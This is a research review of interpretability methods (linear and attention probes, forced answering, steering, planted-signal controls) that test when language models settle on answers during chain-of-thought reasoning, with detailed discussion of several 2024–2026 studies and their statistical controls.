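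Boppana and colleagues infer from the gap between the two probe types that the model doesn't maintain its answer at every token. They think its belief changes at specific tokens, and that a probe has to pool across the text to find them. This is the version in which the answer is at a few tokens in varying places. If all four options share one set of attention weights, as in the formulas above, the probe's success also fits this version better than it fits an exclusive-or, which such a probe couldn't read.

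### Other explanations for the gap

The comparison somewhat favored the attention probe. Boppana and colleagues chose the learning rate and the penalty on large weights using attention probes, then trained the linear probe with the same settings. These settings matter a great deal, since the attention probe itself scored only about 25% at the lowest learning rate. The linear probe has to learn from many uninformative tokens, so it may well need different settings.

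Probes can also fail for purely technical reasons. In a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, Boppana and colleagues found that attention probes decoded the answer early at some layers but failed at most. They suspect that unstable training caused the failures. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), which studies how probe readings change over the course of a response, corrects an earlier version in which an average-pooling probe had scored near chance. The earlier evaluation used a number format so coarse that rounding erased the difference between the scores of the two classes.

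A gap of 56 percentage points is still unlikely to come from poor settings alone. The Gemma experiment used a penalty on large weights tuned for each layer, and its linear probes also stayed near chance until the late layers. But better settings could narrow the gap, so its size is weak evidence of how widely the model spreads its answer.

A pooled probe may also combine evidence that the model has not combined. Suppose the question is whether the cyclist rode more than 25 km in total, and the number 12 is at one token and 18 at another. A probe that weights both tokens equally gets an average of 15, and it can learn that any average above 12.5 means yes. It would then output the right answer before the model had added the two numbers.

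The same can happen when many tokens each carry a faint hint. Suppose a probe choosing between two answers is right 54% of the time when it reads one token. Averaging over 100 independent tokens would raise its accuracy to about 84%. Real tokens repeat much of the same information, so the gain would be smaller, but a pooled probe could make a confident prediction even if nothing in the model had combined the hints.

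Whether this counts as an intermediate belief depends on how the model uses the evidence. Its attention can combine tokens in much the same way. When DeepSeek-R1 was forced to answer early, it often gave the same answer it later reached, so it can evidently combine the evidence when it has to answer. But neither fact shows that the model had already settled on an answer while it was writing. Nanda and colleagues had stronger evidence that Othello-GPT used the information their probe found, because changing that information changed the model's moves.

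### Random labels and control tasks

Boppana and colleagues used the random-label probe to argue that their attention probe reads information already in the model rather than computing the answer itself. The control can't support this conclusion. If each question gets its own random letter, nothing in a new question indicates which letter it received. Even a probe as powerful as DeepSeek-R1, able to solve every question from scratch, would score at chance on the test questions, so a result near chance doesn't show how much computation the probe can do.

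The control does rule out some errors. If copies of the same question had ended up in both the training and test sets, a probe could have memorised their random letters and scored well above chance. The 28.24% is also a useful baseline. Blind guessing among four options gets 25%, but Boppana and colleagues put chance at 28% in one of their figures, and picking the best of many layers raises any score slightly. The linear probe's 31.85% is therefore only about four points above the baseline.

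Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had designed a control that a probe can pass on new text. They were studying whether probes could read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELMo, an earlier language model. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe that memorises the tag for "dog" will also be right about "dog" in a sentence it has never seen. They called the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task selectivity:

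| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network can do nearly as well by memorising words, so its high score is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy on the real tags.

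This works because the same words appear in the training and test data. In the DeepSeek-R1 experiment, each question had its own label, so memorising the labels could not help a probe on the test questions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, but doesn't mention that the labels must be tied to something that reappears in the test data, such as a word.

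Mehrafarin and Konstas used a linear probe to predict whether a given activation from a chain of thought will work when patched into the direct run. Early activations work more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. They tested this with two controls. The first gave all activations at the same position the same random label. The second shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserved the success rate there but broke the link to individual questions. The real probes did better than both controls, so they were detecting more than position. For Llama, the real probe had an AUC of 0.84, against 0.62 for the first control and 0.55 for the second. For Qwen, the figures were 0.80, 0.60 and 0.53.

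A similar control for MMLU-Redux could assign a random letter to each of the 57 subjects. An attention probe could learn these letters from the training questions, and its accuracy on new questions would show how easily it can exploit a question's topic.

Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks are unlike real language because they give each word a fixed random tag, whereas a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy is then to memorise each word's tag and guess the most common tag for unfamiliar words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random tags comes only from the probe. In its experiments, a probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective method, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

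*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes scoring a probe by the number of bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, rather than by accuracy. A probe that has to memorise needs more bits, even if it ends up just as accurate.

These methods mainly address memorisation, but the open question about the attention probe is whether it combines separate facts. A researcher could test that directly by training the same probe to predict a combination the model has no reason to compute, such as whether the first two numbers in a question add up to more than 25. If the probe predicted this as easily as the final answer, its 87.98% would be much weaker evidence that the model had already combined the facts.

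## The answer may not exist until late

A probe also can't find an answer that the model hasn't worked out yet, which is the most likely explanation for Sosis's arithmetic results. If models usually work out their answers late, even better probes won't find them in most of the chain of thought.

### How a model can reason without an answer

A model has to add 12 and 18 to write "The total distance is 30 km", and 40 and 50 to write that the ride took 90 minutes. Neither step requires the average speed. Once both totals are in the text, attention can retrieve them, and one division gives 20 km/h. The text works as a scratchpad, so the model can leave each calculation until it has to write the result.

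Training a model to predict the next token does little to make it compute further ahead. Computing early that the answer is B hardly helps it predict that "90" comes after "the ride took".

A model can't work out the answers to some questions before it starts writing, because they need more dependent steps than its layers can complete. One example is whether the digit 2 occurs an even or an odd number of times in a row of 41 digits. A single extra 2 reverses the answer, so checking 40 of the digits is hardly better than checking none. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found that models scored close to chance on such questions when they had to answer without a chain of thought. Writing one out lets a model go through the digits in order and keep a running count in the text.

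At temperature zero the prefix always determines the final answer, but the model may need many more steps to produce it. Here, an answer is computable at a prefix if the model could produce it in the few passes that forced answering allows. An answer can be computable before the model has computed it. After "30 km in 90 minutes", for example, the model could do the division, but it may not have done so yet if the next words it writes are "so we convert the minutes into hours", which don't require the result.

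| State of the answer at a prefix | Forced answering | A perfect probe |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet computable | Fails | Fails |
| Computable on demand, not computed | Succeeds | Fails |
| Computed | Succeeds | Succeeds |

In practice, both methods can miss an answer. When forced answering succeeds and a probe fails, the model may not have computed the answer, or the answer may be hard for the probe to read. When both fail, the simplest explanation is usually that the answer forms late.

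### Sums and counts

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?". Worked examples in the prompt showed the models how to copy the equations and then write B=5, A=1+5 and A=6. The models solved nearly all the problems.

All problems of one type had the same format, so each token position played the same role in all of them. Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for every combination of position, layer and variable, with 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. No sum appeared in both sets, so a probe could not score well by memorising that 2+3 makes 5. This design avoids several weaknesses of the Gemma experiment, because each position had its own probe, the training set was about 30 times larger, and the gold answer almost always matched the model's final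 answer.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B, across five types of problem, depended on how many calculations a value required:

| Calculations needed | Best probe accuracy before the chain of thought | Best probe accuracy during it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 35.8–50.6% | 100% |
| 2 | 17.2–22.6% | 94.7–100% |
| 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

Scores of about 18% probably reflect no information. On the example problem, the score for A before the chain began was exactly 17.8% in five of the nine models, as would happen if each probe had learned to guess the most common digit.

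During the chain, probe accuracy passed 90% only in the equation where the model wrote the value. It began to rise just a few tokens before the value, so the probes may have been detecting the number the model was about to write.

Values that need one calculation are the best evidence that the model computes on demand. After "B=2+3, B=", Qwen2.5-7B writes 5 as the next token, so its layers can do this sum in a single pass. Yet when the same sum appeared in the question, the best probe read B correctly there only about half the time. Apparently, the model had either partly computed B by then or computed it for only some problems.

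Kudo and colleagues also added an equation that the answer did not depend on, such as C=4+5. Probe accuracy for C never exceeded 44%, and they suggest that the model doesn't compute values that the answer doesn't depend on. The low accuracy is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because before the chain began, accuracy was almost as low for B, which the answer did depend on (47.7%, against 43.7% for C). The gap widened only during the chain, where the model writes the value of B and never writes the value of C.

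These probes could all miss a value spread over several tokens, so Kudo and colleagues also used activation patching. They replaced the activations of a whole equation, four layers at a time, with activations from a problem with different numbers. Replacing "B=2+3" in the question had almost no effect on the value of B that Qwen2.5-7B wrote later, but replacing the copy of the equation in the chain of thought changed it. In other model families, replacing the equation in the question also had a weak effect.

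But Kudo and colleagues held the text of the chain fixed while they patched, so the model could always redo the sum from the copy in that text. Patching would have given much the same results if the model had computed B early and then ignored it. The experiment shows that the model relies on its written steps once they exist, but it is weaker evidence that the model had computed nothing before writing them.

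Xu and colleagues reached a similar result with a nonlinear reader, Tele-Lens. It passes one token's activation h through a small network and then through the matrix L that the model itself uses to score the words in its vocabulary:

h′ = GeLU(hA) B

q = softmax(h′L)

GeLU is a smooth nonlinear function. Training adjusts the matrices A and B, which pass the activation through a bottleneck of 256 numbers, but not L. Xu and colleagues trained one such reader per layer on 12 tasks. They used Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning.

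In the digit-counting task, with one digit left to count, Tele-Lens gave the final answer a probability of 0.51 in both models, where guessing would give 0.50. Right after the last digit, the probability was 0.97 in the 7B model and 0.94 in Qwen3-32B. In another task, the models had to decide whether a list of one-way links contained a path from one point to another. The answer became readable only after the model had written out a complete path or loop.

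With one digit left, the model needed to know only whether the count so far was even and whether the last digit was a 2. Attention could retrieve both facts, so the model could probably compute the answer when needed. As in the exclusive-or problem, a probe that reads a single token can't combine the two facts if they are at different tokens. But in that case the model hasn't combined them either, so an answer split across tokens is also one the model hasn't computed yet. The two explanations differ only when the model has stored a finished answer somewhere the probe doesn't look.

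Xu and colleagues call the models' planning "myopic". They also trained Tele-Lens to predict the next eight tokens. On the 7B model, Tele-Lens had the right token among its top five predictions more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy generally fell after that. Early activations predicted the length of the chain poorly on most tasks. The exceptions were tasks such as digit counting, where a longer question needs a longer chain.

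### How suddenly the answer arrives

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) tests a model on a judgement instead of a calculation. Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation, reasoned about it, and decided whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Mendi and Bent trained linear probes on single activations at several points and compared them with a classifier given only the words of the conversation.

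| What the classifier reads | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Words of the conversation | 0.631 |
| Activation before the chain of thought | 0.664 |
| Activation 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through | 0.64–0.68 |
| Activation at the end | 0.976 |

For at least three-quarters of the chain, the activations predicted the decision hardly better than the conversation did. Without the conversation as a baseline, the probe's 0.66 could have looked like evidence of an early decision, even though most of the signal came from the wording of the input.

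The probes could detect other information early. Before the chain began, a five-way probe identified what sort of contribution the conversation called for, such as correcting a fact or defining a term, with a balanced accuracy of 50.6%. Chance was 20%, and probes trained on shuffled labels got about 29%. Mendi and Bent also fine-tuned a version of the model to decide immediately, and a probe at the end of that version's prompt reached an AUROC of 0.997. The decision is the next token in that version, so the result shows that the method can detect a decision the model is about to write, but a tentative decision might produce a much weaker signal.

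The study trained its probes on 70% of only 196 examples, so they could easily have missed a faint early signal. It probed four positions, which is too few to tell where in the last quarter the rise began. By the end, the model has written out its reasons, and the probe may partly be detecting those. Most of the analyses used conversations shortened to three lines. On full conversations, Mendi and Bent found a modest signal before the chain of thought, and the words alone did not explain it.

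Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, timed the change more finely by forcing an answer after every sentence. They studied GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. Let pᵢ be the model's confidence in its preferred answer after i sentences, out of n in total. The rise at each sentence and the threshold for a guess are then

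Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

τ = p₀ + ½(pₙ − p₀)

The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise. Scalena and colleagues also sort each sentence into one of three stages. A sentence is no-guess if confidence is at or below τ, mid-guess if confidence is above τ but the preferred answer differs from the model's final answer, and final-guess if confidence is above τ and the two answers match.

Suppose a model's confidence is 0.30 at the start and 0.32, 0.35, 0.90 and 0.92 after each of four sentences, and its preferred answer at the end is B. The threshold is 0.61, and the largest rise is 0.55, at the third sentence, so that sentence is the boundary. If the model already prefers B there, it goes straight from no guess to its final guess.

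Two measurements from 3,119 GPT-OSS 20B chains suggest that the change is sudden. The largest rise in confidence was a median of 4.6 times the second largest, and confidence was mostly close to its starting or final level. The definition alone doesn't show that the change is sudden, because every chain has a largest rise, even one where confidence climbs slowly.

The boundary came after 13 to 23% of the tokens in Gemma 4 and after 43 to 68% in GPT-OSS, depending on the dataset. Much of the chain came after the model could give its final answer. But these percentages also depend on how long the model keeps writing after that point. If a model can give its answer after 200 tokens and stops at 400, the boundary is at 50%. If it keeps checking until 1,000 tokens, the boundary is at 20%, even though it could still give its answer after 200.

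Before the boundary, the models often favoured a different answer, or mid-guess. In GPT-OSS, chains with a mid-guess averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for chains without one. Different chains for the same mathematics question tended to pass through the same mid-guesses. A model that reaches its final answer late may therefore have held an intermediate belief in a wrong answer, which a probe trained on the final answer would count as an error.

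Scalena and colleagues call the sentences after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that they have little or no effect on the answer. To test this, they changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS's chains on competition problems by up to five in either direction:

| Numbers changed | Same answer, changes before the boundary | Same answer, changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

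The comparison is uneven because when they changed numbers before the boundary, they also removed everything after it, so the later text could not undo the effect of the change. Changing half the numbers after the boundary still changed more than a quarter of the answers. The later text usually makes no difference when it agrees with the earlier text, but it can override the earlier text when the two conflict.

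Forced answering identifies only when the answer becomes computable, so the boundary is an estimate of the earliest point at which the model could have had its final answer. Scalena and colleagues still found a sign that something inside the model changes there. They trained attention probes on activations from the ends of recent sentences to predict the stage. On competition mathematics, the probes detected the final-guess stage at the boundary or shortly after it in 92% of GPT-OSS chains, 98% of Qwen3 chains and 62% of Gemma 4 chains. The probes predict only whether the answer has settled, not what it is, and they may rely partly on the kind of sentence a model writes once it has a result.

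### Answers that exist before the chain begins

The answer doesn't always form late, because the linear probes in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* predicted the answers to yes-or-no questions before the model had written any reasoning. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", so the answer was not the next word, and the options were in random order, so the probes could not rely on the option letters.

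The probes worked best on tasks where a chain of thought improved accuracy least. In Gemma 2 9B, a chain of thought raised accuracy on logical deduction from 65.4% to 89.6%, and the probe's AUC was 0.878. On questions about acceptable social behaviour, it lowered accuracy from 89.8% to 88.6%, and the AUC was 0.996. In the same study, replacing finished chains with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

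To find out whether the direction has any influence on the answer, the study used steering. The probe direction w is the average activation before "yes" answers minus the average before "no" answers. At every token after the prompt, the experimenters changed the activation at one layer to

h′ = h + αw

A positive α pushes toward "yes" and a negative α toward "no". Random directions of the same length, at right angles to w, served as a comparison. Steering along w often flipped the answer, and did so more effectively than the random directions for every model and dataset. The comparison is necessary because a strong push in any direction can damage the model's reasoning. A model reduced to guessing between "yes" and "no" would change about half its answers, and the flip rate for random directions did level off at around 50%.

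Some of the steered chains contained invented facts that supported the new answer, such as the claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, the facts were correct but the conclusion contradicted them, so the written reasoning can't have produced the answer.

However, the experimenters steered every token after the prompt, including the answer tokens. As the paper acknowledges, this may have changed the answer directly instead of changing a belief the model held at the start. Steering therefore shows that the direction can influence the answer, but not that the model had settled on one before it began to reason. The direction also seems to represent general concepts, such as "impossible" on questions about anachronisms. In the one reasoning model the study tested, probes had some success, but steering rarely changed the answer.

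Boppana and colleagues found early answers in much larger reasoning models. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses on MMLU-Redux, the attention probe's confidence in the final answer started at 90% or higher and never fell below 90%. Stopping each response once the probe's confidence in an answer reached 95% saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy.

On GPQA-Diamond, by contrast, the attention probe and forced answering both started near chance for the same model and improved gradually. So did a second language model that read the chain and reported whether it had reached an answer. Boppana and colleagues had trained the probe on MMLU-Redux, so poor transfer could have delayed its readings, but forced answering needs no training and improved at a similar pace.

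A model's answer can change during a single response. One question asked what a print statement would output in Python 3. At first the probe predicted the answer that is correct for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38 the model wrote about the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer.

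Xu and colleagues also found early signals on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, where Sosis's linear probes had mostly failed. They interpret these as a rough impression instead of a worked-out answer, because Tele-Lens's early readings were less accurate than the answers the model gave without a chain of thought. But Tele-Lens could score lower even if the model had already computed its answer, because Tele-Lens reads one activation, while a model that answers directly can use every token and all of its layers.

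### Difficulty, model size and training

The two sets of results are mostly consistent if an answer forms early when the model can produce it without written steps, and late when it can't. Several studies show this pattern with the model and type of reader held constant. In Qwen2.5-7B, probe accuracy before the chain of thought fell as the number of calculations grew. Tele-Lens found early signals on everyday knowledge but none on digit counting. In DeepSeek-R1, answers formed earlier on MMLU-Redux than on GPQA-Diamond.

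Xu and colleagues tested the idea more directly by skipping the chain whenever Tele-Lens was confident within the first five tokens. With the stricter of two thresholds, they skipped 16.2% of Qwen3-32B's chains on CommonsenseQA, 12.4% on MMLU, 1.2% on GPQA and none on digit counting. Across all tasks they skipped an average of 2.8%, and accuracy fell by 0.03 percentage points. That is a net loss of about one correct answer for every hundred chains skipped, so the early readings picked out questions the model could answer without a chain.

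Difficulty in this sense depends on the model as well as the question, which could explain why larger models have their answers earlier. Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with much smaller Qwen2.5 models trained to imitate it. On MMLU-Redux, probe accuracy was high almost from the start in DeepSeek-R1. It stayed flat until rising late in the three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it began near chance and rose sharply only in the second half. Size may not be the only cause, because the three middle models gave similar results despite a more than fourfold difference in size, and DeepSeek-R1 differs from all the others in architecture and training.

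Kudo and colleagues found a smaller effect of model size. On the example problem, the best probe accuracy for B before the chain was 50.5% in both Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, and 67.4% in 32B. For A, which requires a second calculation, it was about 18% in all three models. A larger model may complete one more step before the chain, but that doesn't help much when the question needs several.

The evidence on training is mixed. Scalena and colleagues found that the position of the boundary depended more on the model family than on task difficulty, in contrast to Boppana and colleagues' result. But they excluded every chain where the model was already right without reasoning, and chains that raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This removes the easy questions, on which Boppana and colleagues found the earliest answers. The remaining differences between families may come from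 training or from how long each model keeps checking. Mendi and Bent showed that training can move a decision to the very start, although their fine-tuned model no longer reasoned before deciding. Xu and colleagues trained a 7B model to reason about digit counting, and it still had no readable answer until it had counted the last digit.

Late formation also can't explain every failure of linear probes. With DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, single-token linear probes stayed near chance on the same responses in which forced answering and attention probes found the answer early. Late formation does fit Sosis's arithmetic results well, because forced answering failed there too. It remains possible in the Gemma experiment, because nobody measured what the model would have answered partway through.

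To show that difficulty is the cause, researchers would have to compare questions within one model and one dataset, because MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond differ in subject matter and chain length as well as difficulty. They could first measure how often the model answers each question correctly without a chain of thought, then check whether the answer becomes readable earlier on the questions it gets right more often. Testing the effect of model size would require several models from one family with the same training, and problems with a known number of steps, like those of Kudo and colleagues. Researchers should report the timing in tokens or completed steps as well as in percentages of the chain, so that extra checking at the end doesn't make the answer seem to appear earlier.

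The best way to test the effect of training would be to compare two versions of the same model, one saved before reinforcement learning and one after. Both would read the same chains of thought, and each would have its own probes and be forced to answer at every step. If forced answering first succeeded at the same step in both versions but probes could read the answer earlier in the trained one, training would have changed when the model computes its answer, or at least how readably it stores it. If forced answering also succeeded earlier, the trained model would be able to do more of the reasoning without writing it down.

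## Probes may read the next candidate to be written

Just before a model writes "18 km/h", its activation has to carry the information that makes "18" the likely next word. A probe can pick up this information whether the model is about to choose 18 or reject it. The probe can therefore look successful when the model is only about to write the answer, and fail when the model is about to write an option it will reject.

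Suppose a model favours 20 km/h from the start but checks 18, 20 and 22 in turn before concluding that the speed is 20. If a probe reads only the candidate about to be written, its accuracy would stay at chance, one in three, during the checks and jump at the conclusion, even though the model favoured 20 throughout. Probe accuracy followed much the same pattern for Sosis and in the Gemma experiment.

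Xu and colleagues' Tele-Lens results suggest that the next word or two is among the easiest things to read from an activation. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) tested a 0.3-billion-parameter model on strings from an artificial grammar with 32 tokens. Small neural networks that read the whole prefix at every layer clearly beat chance only for the next token.

*Exploring belief states in llm chains of thought* found that the probe's performance on Gemma-2-9B dropped at the last token. This also fits the idea that probes read the next candidate to be written, because the model had no candidates left to write at that point.

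### Two targets at one position

Han and colleagues trained two probes on the same activations, one to predict the candidate the model names next and the other to predict its final answer. They used a set of artificial puzzles called DecisionDepth, which involve chains of rules, code names or intervals of values. Each candidate appears once in the puzzle's facts, in the same role and in a random position, so the answer can't be inferred from the wording.

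Han and colleagues turned off the built-in reasoning mode of their main model, Qwen3.5-4B, and prompted it to write a chain of thought. It solved 98.7% of 1,040 puzzles, compared with 18.0% expected from guessing. The researchers kept only the correct chains. When the model named a wrong candidate before the right one, they took the activation at the token just before the first wrong name. This gave them 353 activations where the next candidate named differs from the final answer.

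Both probes compare the activation with a vector for each candidate's name, which comes from the same layer of the same model:

score(k) = (Ux) · (Vaₖ)

Here x is the normalised activation, aₖ is the vector for candidate k, and U and V are matrices that reduce each vector to four numbers. Each candidate's score is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, with weights that depend on the name. The probe can therefore handle candidates that change from puzzle to puzzle.

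The two targets have different chance levels. With six candidates, a random guess at the final answer is right one time in six. The next mention is never the correct candidate in these chains, so a probe that had only learned to rule out the correct candidate would predict the next mention one time in five. Han and colleagues use one in five as the chance level for the next mention. Averaged over puzzles with different numbers of candidates, the chance levels are 18.6% for the final answer and 23.4% for the next mention.

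The emission gap is the difference between what the two probes achieve beyond chance:

gap = (next-mention accuracy − its chance level) − (final-answer accuracy − its chance level)

For Qwen3.5-4B, the probes predicted the next mention with 96.6% accuracy and the final answer with 22.1%:

gap = (96.6 − 23.4) − (22.1 − 18.6) = 73.2 − 3.5 = 69.7 percentage points

Han and colleagues report 69.6, probably because each published figure is a separate median over three training runs. Their 95% interval, 64.8 to 74.4, reflects variation between puzzles but not between training runs.

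They set their criteria before training any probe, in an internal record they have not published. They would count the two signals as separated only if, on at least 150 chains, the next mention was at least three standard errors and 15 percentage points above chance, the final answer was less than three standard errors above chance, and the two differed by at least 10 percentage points. Here the next mention was more than 32 standard errors above chance, and the final answer was 1.7 standard errors above.

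They also grade their own evidence. Results that met every criterion are "primary", and those that fell short of one or cover a narrow case are "limited":

| Model and task | Position | Chains | Next mention (chance) | Final answer (chance) | Gap | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | Before the answer is named | 353 | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) | 69.6 | Primary |
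| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | Any first wrong candidate | 883 | 77.6% (23.6%) | 23.2% (18.7%) | 51.1 | Limited |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | Before the answer is named | 308 | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) | 57.5 | Primary |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | Before the answer is named | 61 | 37.7% (21.9%) | 13.1% (17.8%) | 15.7 | Limited |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | Any first wrong candidate | 379 | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) | 51.1 | Primary |

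The logical deduction questions come from BIG-Bench Hard, a public benchmark. Too few of the chains included a wrong candidate before the answer, so Han and colleagues used the broader set of positions, as their rules required. At those positions, the model may already have written the answer.

In the broader DecisionDepth set, probes read the final answer at 4.5 points above chance, or 3.45 standard errors, so both targets count as readable. Before the answer was named, they still read it at 3.5 points above chance. The main set has only 353 chains, so a 4.5-point excess there would be 2.2 standard errors, and the same weak signal could be present without passing the threshold.

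Two controls make it unlikely that the next-mention probe relied on some other feature of these texts. In the main set, a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 14.4%, and a probe at random positions away from any mention scored 20.4%.

The main result comes from layer 32, the last layer of Qwen3.5-4B, whose output the model converts directly into the next word. A probe there would naturally favour the next name mentioned, so Han and colleagues repeated the test at four earlier layers. At layer 16, probes could read neither the next mention nor the final answer. At layers 20, 24 and 28, they scored 90.6%, 94.6% and 96.6% on the next mention, but between 19.6% and 21.2% on the final answer. At least on these puzzles, then, probes read the next mention much better than the final answer well before the last layer.

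The final answer did become readable just before the model wrote it. The probe's accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion, 39.3% four tokens before, and 85.7% one token before. Two tokens after the mention, accuracy fell to 38.9%, much like the drop Sosis saw after the model had written 120. High accuracy at the end of a chain is therefore poor evidence of when the model decided.

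The final-answer probe's low scores earlier in the chain are harder to interpret. Han and colleagues trained this probe separately, at the same positions where it was used, so it could have learned to ignore the upcoming name. That name can still add noise, but the model may not have worked out the answer yet. Llama-3.1-8B scored at chance when it had to answer the puzzles directly, and reached 51.1% with a chain of thought. So on DecisionDepth, a successful probe may be reading the upcoming name, but the final-answer probe could equally have failed because the model formed its answer late.

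Forced answering at the same positions could help separate these explanations, although unfinished text may distort forced answers too. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied addition with four- and six-digit numbers at three training stages of Olmo-3-7B. In chains that ended correctly, the model could often give the right sum before it began to reason. Its forced answers became much less accurate after the first few steps, then recovered near the end. Dalton suggests that a half-finished calculation may push the model toward intermediate quantities even when it still has enough information for the final answer.

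Early correct answers in this experiment were also rarely stable. Halfway through the chain, at most 18.8% of runs in any group had reached a point after which every forced answer was right.

### Planted signals

A final-answer score near chance could simply mean that the probe is insensitive. To check, Han and colleagues planted a signal by adding the correct candidate's vector to each activation and retraining the probe:

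h′ = h + d × a(correct)

The dose d is 1 for the full vector, 0.1 for a tenth of it and 0.03 for roughly a thirtieth. On DecisionDepth, the final-answer probe then scored:

| Dose | Qwen3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 18.6% | 19.2% |
| No planted signal | 22.1% | 24.0% |
| 0.03 | 24.9% | 21.7% |
| 0.1 | 31.7% | 28.9% |
| 1 | 97.5% | 86.7% |

At a tenth of the full dose, both probes scored clearly higher than on the unaltered activations. If the models had stored the final answer this strongly and in this form, the probes would have detected it. Han and colleagues conclude that any natural signal of this kind is weaker than about a thirtieth of the full dose in Qwen and between a thirtieth and a tenth in Llama. These bounds are rough because the smallest dose lowered Llama's score by 2.3 points, about one standard error, so the test can't distinguish signals this faint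 from noise.

The test also gives little evidence about whether the probe would detect an answer stored in another form. The probe compares the activation with the candidates' vectors, so a planted candidate vector is about the easiest signal for it to detect. A model might instead store its choice in a direction unrelated to the candidate's name, or in a nonlinear pattern, and the probe could miss it however strong the signal was.

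On logical deduction, the probe recovered the full dose with 87.9% accuracy, but at a tenth of that dose its accuracy was 17.7%, close to the 17.3% expected by chance. The low final-answer score on this task could therefore easily be due to the probe being insensitive.

Planted signals serve the same purpose outside the search for intermediate beliefs. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers first checked that their curvature measurement returned known values on planted directions, so that they could distinguish a real absence from a faulty measurement. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), a similar check showed that the test became reliable only when the planted signal was about 7.7 times as strong as the one in the real data, so the paper's negative result does not rule out weaker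 signals.

A probing experiment that gives no false detections can still miss a real signal. In *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) studied probes that predict whether an image classifier is correct. They found a flaw in how researchers choose the final version of a probe during training, and fixing it removed every false detection from their main comparison. But the corrected comparison missed a small planted signal in all 20 runs in each of two settings. A different statistical test detected the same signal in 11 runs in one setting and 10 in the other.

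### Larger probes and MMLU before reasoning

The DecisionDepth probe has only 20,480 weights for Qwen, so a larger probe might find an answer that it misses. Han and colleagues trained four probes of increasing size on activations from before the chain of thought, with no penalty on large weights and 120 passes through the data. The largest was a neural network with 6.3 million weights. Accuracy on the training puzzles rose with size from 30.0% to 95.9% because the larger probes memorised them, but accuracy on new puzzles stayed between 15.7% and 19.3%, where chance is 17.6%.

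These activations come from before the model has written any reasoning, when it may not yet have an answer to detect. The study doesn't show whether a larger reader would succeed on activations from just before the model writes a wrong candidate's name.

Han and colleagues also looked for the final answer before the model began reasoning on MMLU questions, where early answers are more plausible. They first compared activations with vectors for the text of each option. Many of the options have similar meanings, and the probe failed to recover a planted signal, so they recorded the attempt as uninformative.

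The second attempt replaced the text vectors with four fixed vectors, one for each option's position in the list. The probe now recovered a planted position every time at full dose and 88.2% of the time at a tenth of that dose. On the real activations it scored 26.6%, while always choosing the most common position would have scored 27.6%.

They grade this result as limited because it covers one position, one layer and one prompt. They originally planned to call such an outcome "No Early Belief" but changed the label to say only that the probe detected no signal. There is no particular reason to expect the model to store its answer as the four planted vectors. Boppana and colleagues did decode early answers on similar questions, but with different probes, layers, positions and prompts, so the two results are compatible.

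### A reversal on Qwen3-8B

Han and colleagues then tried to test reasoning models under conditions closer to those of Boppana and colleagues. They began with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 and an attention probe that read a 64-token window. Before the first mention of a rejected option, the probe predicted the next option with 79.4% accuracy and the final answer with 30.3%, which resembles the DecisionDepth result.

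But a probe trained on shuffled next-option labels scored 42.6% instead of the expected 33.3% or so. The model tends to discuss its options in order, so some letters are easier to guess than others. Han and colleagues withheld their verdict and graded the experiment as not supporting their claim. Shuffling labels within each position, as Mehrafarin and Konstas did, could measure the effect of this order, because it would preserve any tendency to discuss A early and D late.

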